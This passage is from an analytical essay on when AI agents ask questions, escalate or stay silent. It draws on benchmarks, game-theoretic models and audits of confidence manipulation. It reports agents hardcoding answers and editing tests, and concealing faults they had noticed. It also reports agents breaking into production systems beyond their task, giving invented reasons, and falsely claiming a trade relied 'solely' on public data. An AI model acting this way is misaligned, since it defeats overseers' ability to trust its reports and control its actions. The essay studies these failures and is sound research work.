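The threshold rule applies only once an agent has recognised that there is something to decide. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated human, who supplied a fact only if the question was about it. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to work out what to ask.

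Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, though its questions were just as relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly as many gaps as Claude, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. The pass rates look especially bad because missing a single gap meant failing the task.

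Having agents ask everything at the start probably wouldn't solve this, because most gaps became visible only once work had begun. When Claude had only the task description and couldn't look at the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could.

Waiting to ask can also make the answer less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agent had asked. They reason that an answer can recover only the work that doesn't yet depend on a wrong assumption, so it helps less as more of the work comes to depend on one. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time if the answer came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths, and 39% at seven-tenths, no better than if it never came (40%). Information about which data to use stayed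 somewhat useful for longer, and in code repair, agents that learned a rule late still did better than those that never learned it. Some of these comparisons rest on very few tasks.

The same researchers gave three models incomplete instructions in 100 sessions each and let them decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late for a question about the goal to help much.

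### How people respond to being asked

Each question also leaves people with less attention for the next one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

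In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted these reasons, so the percentages are approximate, but the model appears to stop most often to present a set of options it has written. It does this nearly three times as often as it asks about an unclear request.

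Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the system, but do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

That is plausible, though the data are also consistent with other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The product requires manual approval by default, so some of the change is people adjusting their settings. And users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

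Later figures from Anthropic are less consistent with careful monitoring. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically. Estimating the risk would require knowing how much work those agents did safely, but the reports do show that users who tire of permission requests can end up with mishandled files.

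An agent that treats past approvals as evidence of what people want could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

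### Does repetition wear people down?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

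Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. This argument is not very convincing, because it is reasonable to check less when something usually works. Better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during those months, but the study did not measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in how reviewers of AI code behave, but not the decline in the language of their reviews that habituation would predict.

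Anthropic's test with planted commands avoids this difficulty, because refusing them was always right. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. Some of the decline may be because people who click quickly see more requests, so they are overrepresented late in a session. However, the low refusal rate early in a session is at least as worrying as the later one.

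Hospitals and clinics have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders that software showed to 112 clinicians. They compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, where people get too many alerts at once to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to the same alert over time.

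The data supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional one they received per patient visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. If people respond to agents' questions in the same way, sending fewer requests would help more than changing how they look. However, the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

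Baseman, Revere and colleagues measured memory instead of acceptance in *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (2013). They telephoned health workers a few days after sending a public health message and asked what it had been about. Each extra message per week from the local health department lowered the odds of remembering correctly by 41%, with a wide 95% interval of 13% to 61%.

### What a trivial question costs

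These two results allow a rough calculation of how trivial questions affect a serious one. Suppose the storage agent needs to ask whether auditors require the old backups, and the manager would read that question properly 90% of the time if it came alone. The table shows how that chance falls if each additional question lowers it by 30%, as with the reminders, or lowers the odds by 41%, as with the health messages.

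| Trivial questions alongside | Serious question read (30% lower chance each) | Serious question read (41% lower odds each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 84% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 3 | 31% | 65% |
| 5 | 15% | 39% |

Neither study measured whether people read an agent's questions, so only the general pattern is informative. Under either assumption, five trivial questions make the manager more likely than not to miss the serious one.

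The threshold rule should also count the cost of lost attention. Suppose one session in 100 contains a serious question, and missing it costs $10,000. Adding one trivial question to every session then costs an average of $27 under the first assumption (27 points × 1% × $10,000), or about $6 under the second. With $10 of the manager's time, the total is $37 or $16. For a $40 mistake, the threshold falls from 75% to 7.5% or 60%. An agent choosing between two possibilities can be right at least half the time by picking the likelier one, so with a threshold of 7.5% it should never ask the trivial question.

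An agent will therefore ask too much if it applies the threshold to each question separately and counts only the minutes it takes to answer. It would do better to rank its possible questions and ask only the most valuable. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the expected result of the best action with the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without it.

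Suppose there is a 20% chance that auditors need the backups, and that deleting them would then cost $10,000. Over the first month, deleting without asking is worth $1,000 on average ($3,000 in savings minus 20% of $10,000), so an agent that doesn't ask should archive them instead, which is worth $2,400. If it asks first, it can delete the backups 80% of the time and archive them otherwise, which averages $2,880. The question is therefore worth $480 more than archiving without asking. Asking whether to run the job on Tuesday or Wednesday is worth nothing if the result is the same.

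Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model on this principle. They removed details from long descriptions of images and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant asked fewer questions than the untrained one and produced images closer to what people were aiming for. The participants knew what they wanted because they were trying to reproduce a reference image. People who are still deciding what they want may be harder to help.

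### The cost of never asking

An assistant can ask fewer questions by guessing what a user wants from what most people want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models the choice between asking and guessing. Each user has several yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two types with opposite tastes, but each preference has some chance of departing from the user's type. The assistant asks about some preferences and guesses the rest. Its score is the number of preferences it gets right minus the number of questions it asked.

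Suppose a travel assistant has to make ten choices between an expensive and a cheap option. Nine travellers in ten generally prefer the expensive options and one in ten the cheap ones, but every traveller wants the opposite of their usual preference on 10% of choices. If the assistant asks nothing, it does best by picking the expensive option every time. It gets nine choices right for a typical traveller and one right for a traveller with cheap tastes, for an average score of 8.2.

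Suppose the assistant instead asks about two of the choices and switches to cheap options if both answers are "cheap". Travellers with cheap tastes then get about eight choices right instead of one, and the others still get about nine. But the average score, after subtracting two points for the questions, falls to 7.0. An assistant that maximises the average will therefore never ask, so one traveller in ten will get a trip that is almost entirely wrong.

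Better calibration wouldn't fix this. The assistant that asks nothing makes the right choice about 82% of the time, so an 82% confidence estimate is already calibrated. If it asked only when its confidence was below 75%, it would never ask. The 82% estimate is accurate for travellers as a whole but far too high for the minority, and the assistant can't tell which travellers are in that minority without asking.

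Park and colleagues also tested their approach on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The assistant had to guess each person's two favorites among ten kinds, and each question it asked reduced the score by 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. The average score was highest with four questions. When the researchers gave extra weight to the people with the lowest scores, the best number rose to nine, and with still more weight it rose to all ten. But in their theoretical model, enough concern for the worst-off can bring the best number back down to zero, because some people's tastes are so unusual that a few answers don't help the assistant guess the rest.

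The model assigns everyone the same burden per question and treats all wrong guesses as equally bad. Neither assumption holds for the storage agent. Most customers can probably delete year-old backups safely, and an agent that has learned this will judge deletion worth the risk. The finance manager whose auditors require seven years of records is in the minority, and would lose far more from a wrong guess than the others would by answering one question.

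## Why a system may gain by staying silent

The travel assistant that never asks makes the best guess it can from what it knows. An agent can also stay silent when it knows something its principal would want to hear, most obviously because their interests conflict. In several formal models, though, an agent gains by staying silent even when it wants exactly what its principal wants.

### Asking when both sides want the same thing

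*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the person always decides correctly, a robot that waits will carry out every plan that helps them and none that harms them.

Suppose deleting the old backups would either gain the finance manager $2,000 or cost them $10,000, and only the manager knows which. The table gives the average result of each choice, first for a manager who is always right and then for one who gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Doing nothing is worth $0.

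| Agent's estimate that deletion is fine | Delete without asking | Ask, manager always right | Ask, manager wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$400 | $1,600 | $1,240 |
| 95% | $1,400 | $1,900 | $1,660 |
| 99% | $1,880 | $1,980 | $1,772 |

With a perfect manager, the agent always does better by asking, but the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. With a fallible manager, an agent that is 99% sure does better by deleting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions of both results. A robot never does worse by waiting for a rational person to decide, but a robot that is certain what the person wants has reason to wait only if the person is rational. They don't consider this a flaw in every case, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

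An agent's willingness to ask therefore depends on how uncertain it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But a very uncertain robot defers so much that it is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. The game also assumes that asking has no downside. If it has one, even a perfect manager isn't always worth asking, as in the threshold rule.

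### When the agent knows more than the person

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. But an agent that has just read through a company's storage account usually knows things the manager doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information the other lacks, while keeping their goals identical and the person fully rational.

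In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

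| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, but can't tell the person which code it has. A person on version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from agreeing, so they refuse. A person on version 2.0 expects an average of +2, so they agree. The average payoff across all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. But legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, so the average rises to 7/4. Asking about legacy code does harm because the person, reasoning correctly from what they know, would block it on version 1.0, where running it is good.

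If the assistant could say which code it had, the person would choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. They also prove that a smaller improvement in communication can make the assistant defer less. In their example, the assistant faces one of three situations, two with high stakes and one with low stakes. If it has no way to describe the situation, it asks in all three. If it has two messages, it can use one for each high-stakes situation and act alone in the low-stakes one, because using either message for the low-stakes situation too would make that message less precise. A one-line approval request similarly limits what the assistant can convey.

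Giving the person more information can also lead the assistant to ask less. In a variant of the file example, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but about only one kind when the person knows the full number.

Silence may still be a problem even though it benefits the person in all these examples. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so the policy that scores best may not be the one they would want. The examples show that shared goals don't guarantee deference, but not how often such exceptions arise in practice. Garber and colleagues themselves wonder whether the examples are natural.

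### When asking would not change the answer

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which an AI system's silence hurts everyone. The model extends *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI agent chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab will probably bring down the stack. The floor operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%.

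The grab is worth −840 on average if there is a hazard and +430 if there isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she estimates the grab's value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it if asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot predicts her approval, so it goes ahead without asking to avoid that loss, even though it has information about the bracket and shares the operator's goals.

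The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then treats the request as a warning and stops the grab. Tong puts the average gain from this understanding at 96. This is another reason to avoid trivial questions, besides the attention they use up. If the robot asks about every shelf, the operator can't tell from a question that a shelf is dangerous.

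A real agent could write "the bracket is broken", which the robot in the model can't do. That would solve the problem if the operator read the message and believed it. Tong also finds that repetition can help, because the operator learns from past outcomes and requests, but learning from outcomes requires some hazardous grabs to go ahead first.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) identifies three reasons an assistant may have to interfere with what a person sees, even when it has the same goals as that person.

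The first reason is to pass on private knowledge. A person wants a version of a software package that works with the rest of the system, and asks an assistant to list the available versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible but can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. The person then picks a working version without noticing that anything is missing. A person who knew the assistant's rule would learn more from the shortened list than from the full one.

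Another reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two general-purpose computers, and the assistant will later have to choose between a general-purpose computer and one built for graphics processors. The assistant can present one of the two current options as a graphics machine and see which the person picks, in effect asking a clarifying question with a false option.

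The assistant may also withhold information to protect the person from their own mistakes. In the third example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The person errs more often when the options look close in value. Under Emmons and colleagues' formula for such errors, a reader of the manual picks correctly about 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average result of 3.86. A reader of the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average, picks it 98% of the time, and averages 3.93, so hiding the exact values helps slightly.

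The first two reasons would disappear if communication took no time or effort and both sides understood each other perfectly. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication works this way, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. In the storage example, a self-serving agent might leave the archive move off the list, but so might a helpful agent that had found out the move wouldn't work. Still, an agent that can write whole sentences can usually do better by listing the move and saying what is wrong with it.

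### What a small conflict of interest does to messages

An AI system's goals often differ a little from those of the people it works for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents gather information that is hard for the principal, whoever they act for, to observe, and that they may or may not share it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model of what they would share. Economists call it a cheap-talk model because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and nobody can verify it.

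Let t be the best share of the company's old data to delete. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows t and sends the manager a message, and the manager then decides how much to delete. The manager's loss is the squared distance between the share deleted and t. The agent would like the manager to delete t + b, where b is 0.05, or five percentage points, perhaps because the agent gets credit for savings.

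Exact reports can't last. If the manager believed them, the agent would report 0.45 when the truth was 0.40. The manager would learn to subtract 0.05, and the agent would then exaggerate more. Only vague messages survive, each of which says no more than which range t lies in. The number of ranges, N, has to satisfy

```
2 × b × N × (N − 1) < 1
```

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so the agent can convey at most three different messages.

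| Message | True best share | Share the manager deletes |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Some" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "A lot" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The agent has no reason to lie about these ranges. When t is 0.13, it wants the manager to delete 0.18, which is as far from 0.07 as from 0.30, so it is indifferent between the first two messages. When t is lower it prefers "a little", and when t is higher it prefers "some". The ranges get wider towards the top because the agent wants to exaggerate upwards. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more would allow no informative messages.

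In this model, a slightly biased agent that acts silently can serve its manager better than one that asks, because a question leaves out so much of what the agent knows. With three messages, the manager's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 13 percentage points. If the manager let the agent decide, the error would equal the agent's bias, 5 points. Delegation remains better until the bias reaches about 29 points, where the manager does equally well by ignoring the agent and deleting half.

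The model gives only weak support for silent agents in practice. In the model, the manager knows the size of the bias, but few real managers do. The model also treats deleting too much and deleting too little as equally bad, though deleting too much is usually worse. Most importantly, people can often verify what an agent tells them. If the agent quotes a retention rule, for example, the manager can open the document and check it.

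### What silence gives away

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Staying silent is surprisingly hard for the sender in these disclosure models.

Suppose the storage agent has drawn up a clean-up plan whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can prove the quality or say nothing, and it wants the manager to rate the plan as highly as possible. If the manager assumed that a plan without evidence was average, at 0.5, an agent with a better plan would show its evidence. Plans without evidence would then average 0.25, so agents with plans above 0.25 would show their evidence too. The argument repeats until only an agent with the worst possible plan stays silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this result, known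 as unravelling, to papers by Viscusi, Milgrom and Grossman from around 1980.

Unravelling depends on the manager knowing that the agent has something to report. In a model by the accounting researcher Ronald Dye, which Jung and Kwon later developed, the sender sometimes knows nothing and can't prove it. An informed sender with bad news can then pass for an uninformed one. Let q be the probability that the agent knows nothing and τ the quality below which an informed agent stays silent. For quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the equation in Bertomeu and colleagues becomes

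```
q × (0.5 − τ) = (1 − q) × τ² / 2,    which gives    τ = √q / (1 + √q)
```

| Chance that the agent is informed | Hides everything below | Silent cases | Silent cases that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, the silent agents are a mix of uninformed ones, whose plans average 0.5, and informed ones, whose hidden plans average 0.21. A manager who hears nothing is right to estimate the plan's quality at 0.41, and any agent with a better plan gains by speaking. Silence is more suspicious when the sender is more likely to be informed, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) also finds. This helps the manager because, as the table shows, an agent that is almost certainly informed can hide only very bad news.

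This is why a log of what the agent has read is useful. A manager who can see that the agent opened the retention policy won't mistake its silence about the policy for ignorance. The log is only a partial remedy, because an agent that chooses what to read could leave the policy unopened.

An agent may also stay silent because reporting is costly. If the manager knows that the agent is informed, but proving the plan's quality costs the agent 0.05, the agent will hide any quality below 0.10. Bertomeu and colleagues treat the cost of reporting and the chance of ignorance as versions of one obstacle, a reporting cost that only the agent knows and that is infinite when the agent is ignorant.

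All of this assumes that the manager reasons correctly about what is missing, which people in the fault-tree study did badly. If the manager instead takes silence to mean "average", the agent can hide everything below 0.5, however well informed it is.

### What agents do when they find a problem

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether coding agents report a fault or cheat their way around it. All nine programming problems had known faults in the software or data that checked the answers, so an agent could solve a problem correctly and still fail the tests. A run counted as reward hacking, or cheating, if the agent hardcoded answers or edited the test files. Eight models from five developers each attempted every problem five times under each condition, giving 360 runs per condition.

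In some conditions the agent had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority instead of going ahead. In others it had a written policy that prohibited hardcoding and editing tests.

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the instructions | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
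| Channel and policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating. The remaining cases all came from Google's two Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. The share of problems solved and the cost per run didn't detectably change between the first condition and the last.

The experiment also measured how often agents kept quiet about something they had noticed. A language model that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found concerns about the tests in 44.3% of all 1,800 runs. The submitted answers mentioned a concern in only 11.8%, although agents could have added a sentence to their answer in every condition. Even when agents had a reporting tool, they used it in only 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it. Of their 154 reports, 153 named the real fault.

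Combining the measures has a large and statistically solid effect, but it is harder to judge how much of that effect comes from the channel. The instructions told agents that escalating "is always preferable to gaming the tests", and a neutral description might have reduced cheating less. The channel alone lowered cheating by 8.6 points while agents used it in 16.4% of runs, which suggests that about half the reports came from agents that would have been honest anyway. Gomez also included only models that cheated in at least 8% of runs to begin with and took all nine problems from one benchmark, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to other models or tasks.

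The same pattern has caused damage. Gomez recounts that in an internal security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the faults, they looked for workarounds and eventually broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident.

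### Agents with something to hide

Unlike Gomez's agents, those in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) have a secret to protect. They are personal agents that assign work on behalf of four employees in a simulated company. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have confided to colleagues that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of the two has to work with him, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking the other agents for their reasons. An agent can break a confidence by giving the real reason, invent another reason, refuse to explain, or give in.

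In the standard setting, 135 of 140 agents running on openly available models tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 made false claims or presented a true but secondary consideration as their real reason, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed the secret, compared with 29% under a general instruction to keep private matters private and 1% under a strict and specific one.

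The result comes from agents that were under pressure and had almost no chance to escalate. Their employees were unavailable and had told them not to wait for approval, and the researchers instructed them not to hand the decision to anyone else. The agents were also keeping a secret for their principals. Many people would want an agent to do that, but not by inventing reasons.

An example in *When Agents Collude* (2026) is closer to the finance manager's problem. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, trades after receiving an inside tip about a merger. In its private reasoning, it plans to leave the tip out of its report. When its manager asks about the trade, the agent replies that it relied "solely" on public market data. The paper classifies this as concealment by omission, but the word "solely" makes the answer false. One transcript can't show how common this behavior is, and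 larger models may behave differently.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, study teams in which one agent has information the others lack and omits or distorts details to raise its own payoff. Across this and related kinds of self-serving behaviour, they found that warnings in the instructions were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them. In Gomez's test, the written policy worked better than these warnings did with most of the models, but not with the two from Google.

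### What training rewards

An agent can learn to stay silent without having secrecy as a goal. Suppose it gets 1 point during training for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. On a broken task, it can pass only by cheating, which works one time in ten. Cheating then gets 0.1 points on average, while reporting the fault gets none. Training strengthens whichever behavior scores higher, so the agent reports faults less often, even though no designer intended this. According to Gomez, OpenAI found that its agents probed systems outside their task more as one training run progressed, and that training had rewarded this probing.

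OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Such a reward has to depend on whether the report is correct. If any report earned half the reward for success, an agent would do best to report every task on which it had less than an even chance of success, and people would spend their time reading reports about tasks that were hard but not broken.

Training on human ratings has a similar weakness, because raters can judge only what they see. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can reward an agent for hiding error messages. They contrast this with an assistant that shares the person's goals. In their example, the assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment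 averages −0.5, so the person skips it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on. An agent trained for good ratings may leave it off, because a missing log looks better to raters than a failure message.

However, Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that ratings can also reward needless questions. The effect probably depends on whether the question makes the agent look attentive or reveals that something has gone wrong.

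Developers sometimes deliberately train systems to withhold information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents representing one party to reveal less to the other, and rewards them more when an opponent can recover less from their replies. The agents must still be truthful, and legal or ethical duties to disclose take priority over withholding. This training is reasonable for an agent that negotiates on someone's behalf, but developers who use it should check that the agent doesn't also become guarded with its own principal.

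### Habit or intent

Suppose the storage agent reads the retention rule, then deletes the backups without mentioning the rule. It may have a trained habit of finishing the job without comment, or it may have left the rule out because mentioning it would have stopped the job. The test of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss also applies here. A tester could keep the agent's knowledge the same and vary whether reporting the rule stops the job or changes nothing. An agent acting from habit would stay silent in both cases. If the agent stays silent only when a report would stop the job, its silence depends on the consequences, which is much closer to intent.

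None of the studies above includes this exact test, but Gomez's results offer some clues. Six models often noticed the faults without reporting them, but reported accurately once they had a tool and a rule. Their earlier silence looks more like a habit, or the result of a missing prompt, than a determined effort to conceal. The Gemini models' resistance could reflect a stronger trained tendency to cheat, but Gomez can't separate that from other differences between the model families.

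Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't settle whether it meant to deceive, because the written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of what drives its behaviour. For this reason, Taraz and colleagues left intent out of their definition of deception and counted systematic attempts to make someone believe something false. In many of their transcripts, an agent acknowledged the evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't really false. People reason this way too, and it is hard to classify as either an honest mistake or a lie.

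The distinction matters to the developer, who has to choose a remedy, but hardly to the finance manager, because the backups are gone either way. If the silence is a habit, a reporting tool, a clear rule and better rewards in training should help. But an agent whose silence depends on the consequences may report faithfully whenever it expects someone to check, so the developer would also have to audit cases where the agent stayed silent and had no reason to expect a check.

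## How operators and outsiders can trigger or suppress escalation

An agent's training, the company that operates it, and outsiders who control something it reads can all affect when it escalates a case to a person. The company or an outsider can cause false escalation, where a person receives a case that the system could have settled. This delays or denies a service or overloads reviewers. They can also suppress escalation, so that a case never reaches a person who should have seen it.

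Take a lender whose software decides clear loan applications and refers the rest to a loan officer.

| Who interferes | False escalation | Suppressed escalation |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | Sends unwanted applicants into a slow review | Keeps doubtful rejections away from loan officers |
| An outsider | Swamps loan officers with pointless referrals | Gets a fraudulent application approved without review |

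### Refusing people by being unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes how a lender could disguise discrimination as caution. The lender wants to turn away a certain group, but rejecting them openly might attract regulators' attention. It alters its model to report low confidence for that group, so those applicants face a long review or demands for more documents, and many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can say it was being careful.

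The lender can do this with a written policy that treats everyone alike. For example, it could refer every application on which the model's confidence is below 80%. If the model reports 60% confidence for the unwanted group, even though it is right about them 95% of the time, all of their applications go to review.

Rabanser and colleagues prove that the owner of a standard neural network can always build a version that changes its confidence on a chosen range of inputs and behaves identically on all others. They also demonstrate a more practical method, Mirage, which retrains the model to be less confident about those inputs while still ranking the correct answer first. The lender therefore keeps its accurate predictions, and the model passes accuracy tests. These tests check only whether the top answer is right, so a correct "will repay" counts the same at 60% confidence as at 95%.

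An operator could also inflate the model's confidence. If the model reports 95% confidence on cases where it is right only 60% of the time, those mistakes never reach a loan officer. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes this work, warns that manipulating confidence can be used both to deny service and to hide errors.

### What a calibration test measures

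A calibration test compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. The auditor runs the model on cases with known outcomes and sorts them into bins by confidence, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. For each bin, the auditor takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

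```
ECE = sum over all bins of
      (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|
```

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past applications, 100 of them from the unwanted group.

| Applications | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 900 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Unwanted group | 100 | 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.035 |

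Accuracy is 95% in both rows, so an accuracy test detects no problem, even if the auditor checks each group separately. The calibration test does detect one, because a model that honestly reports 60% confidence should be right on about 60 of the 100 applications, and this one is right on 95.

The ECE is still only 0.035, because the group is small. The largest gap in any single bin is 0.35, which is a much clearer signal. But that gap can shrink too, because a bin contains everyone with similar confidence. Suppose 100 of the other applicants are truly hard to judge, and the model is 60% confident and 60% accurate on them. The lower bin then holds 200 applications with an accuracy of 77.5%, so its gap falls to 0.175, although the ECE remains 0.035. Overconfident answers in the same bin could cancel the gap entirely. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should therefore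 also calculate the gap for that group alone.

The tests of implicit thresholds showed that models are often badly calibrated even when no one has tampered with them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bad intent.

### Auditing a model that the lender keeps secret

A lender will usually refuse to hand its model to an auditor, and it could make up any confidence scores it reports instead. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a five-step audit that uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else.

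1. The auditor supplies reference data, here past applications with known outcomes. The number of bins and the largest acceptable gap, called α, are public.

2. The lender commits to its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The auditor can't see the model, and the lender can't swap it for another without the auditor noticing.

3. For each reference application, the lender proves that the prediction and its confidence came from running the committed model on that application.

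4. The lender sorts the applications into bins and proves that it did so correctly. Three hidden tallies record how many applications each bin holds, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of correct predictions.

5. The lender proves whether the gap in every bin is within α. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The sealing relies on simple algebra. For each hidden number x, the lender holds a tag M, and the auditor holds two secret numbers, K and Δ, such that

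```
M = K + Δ × x
```

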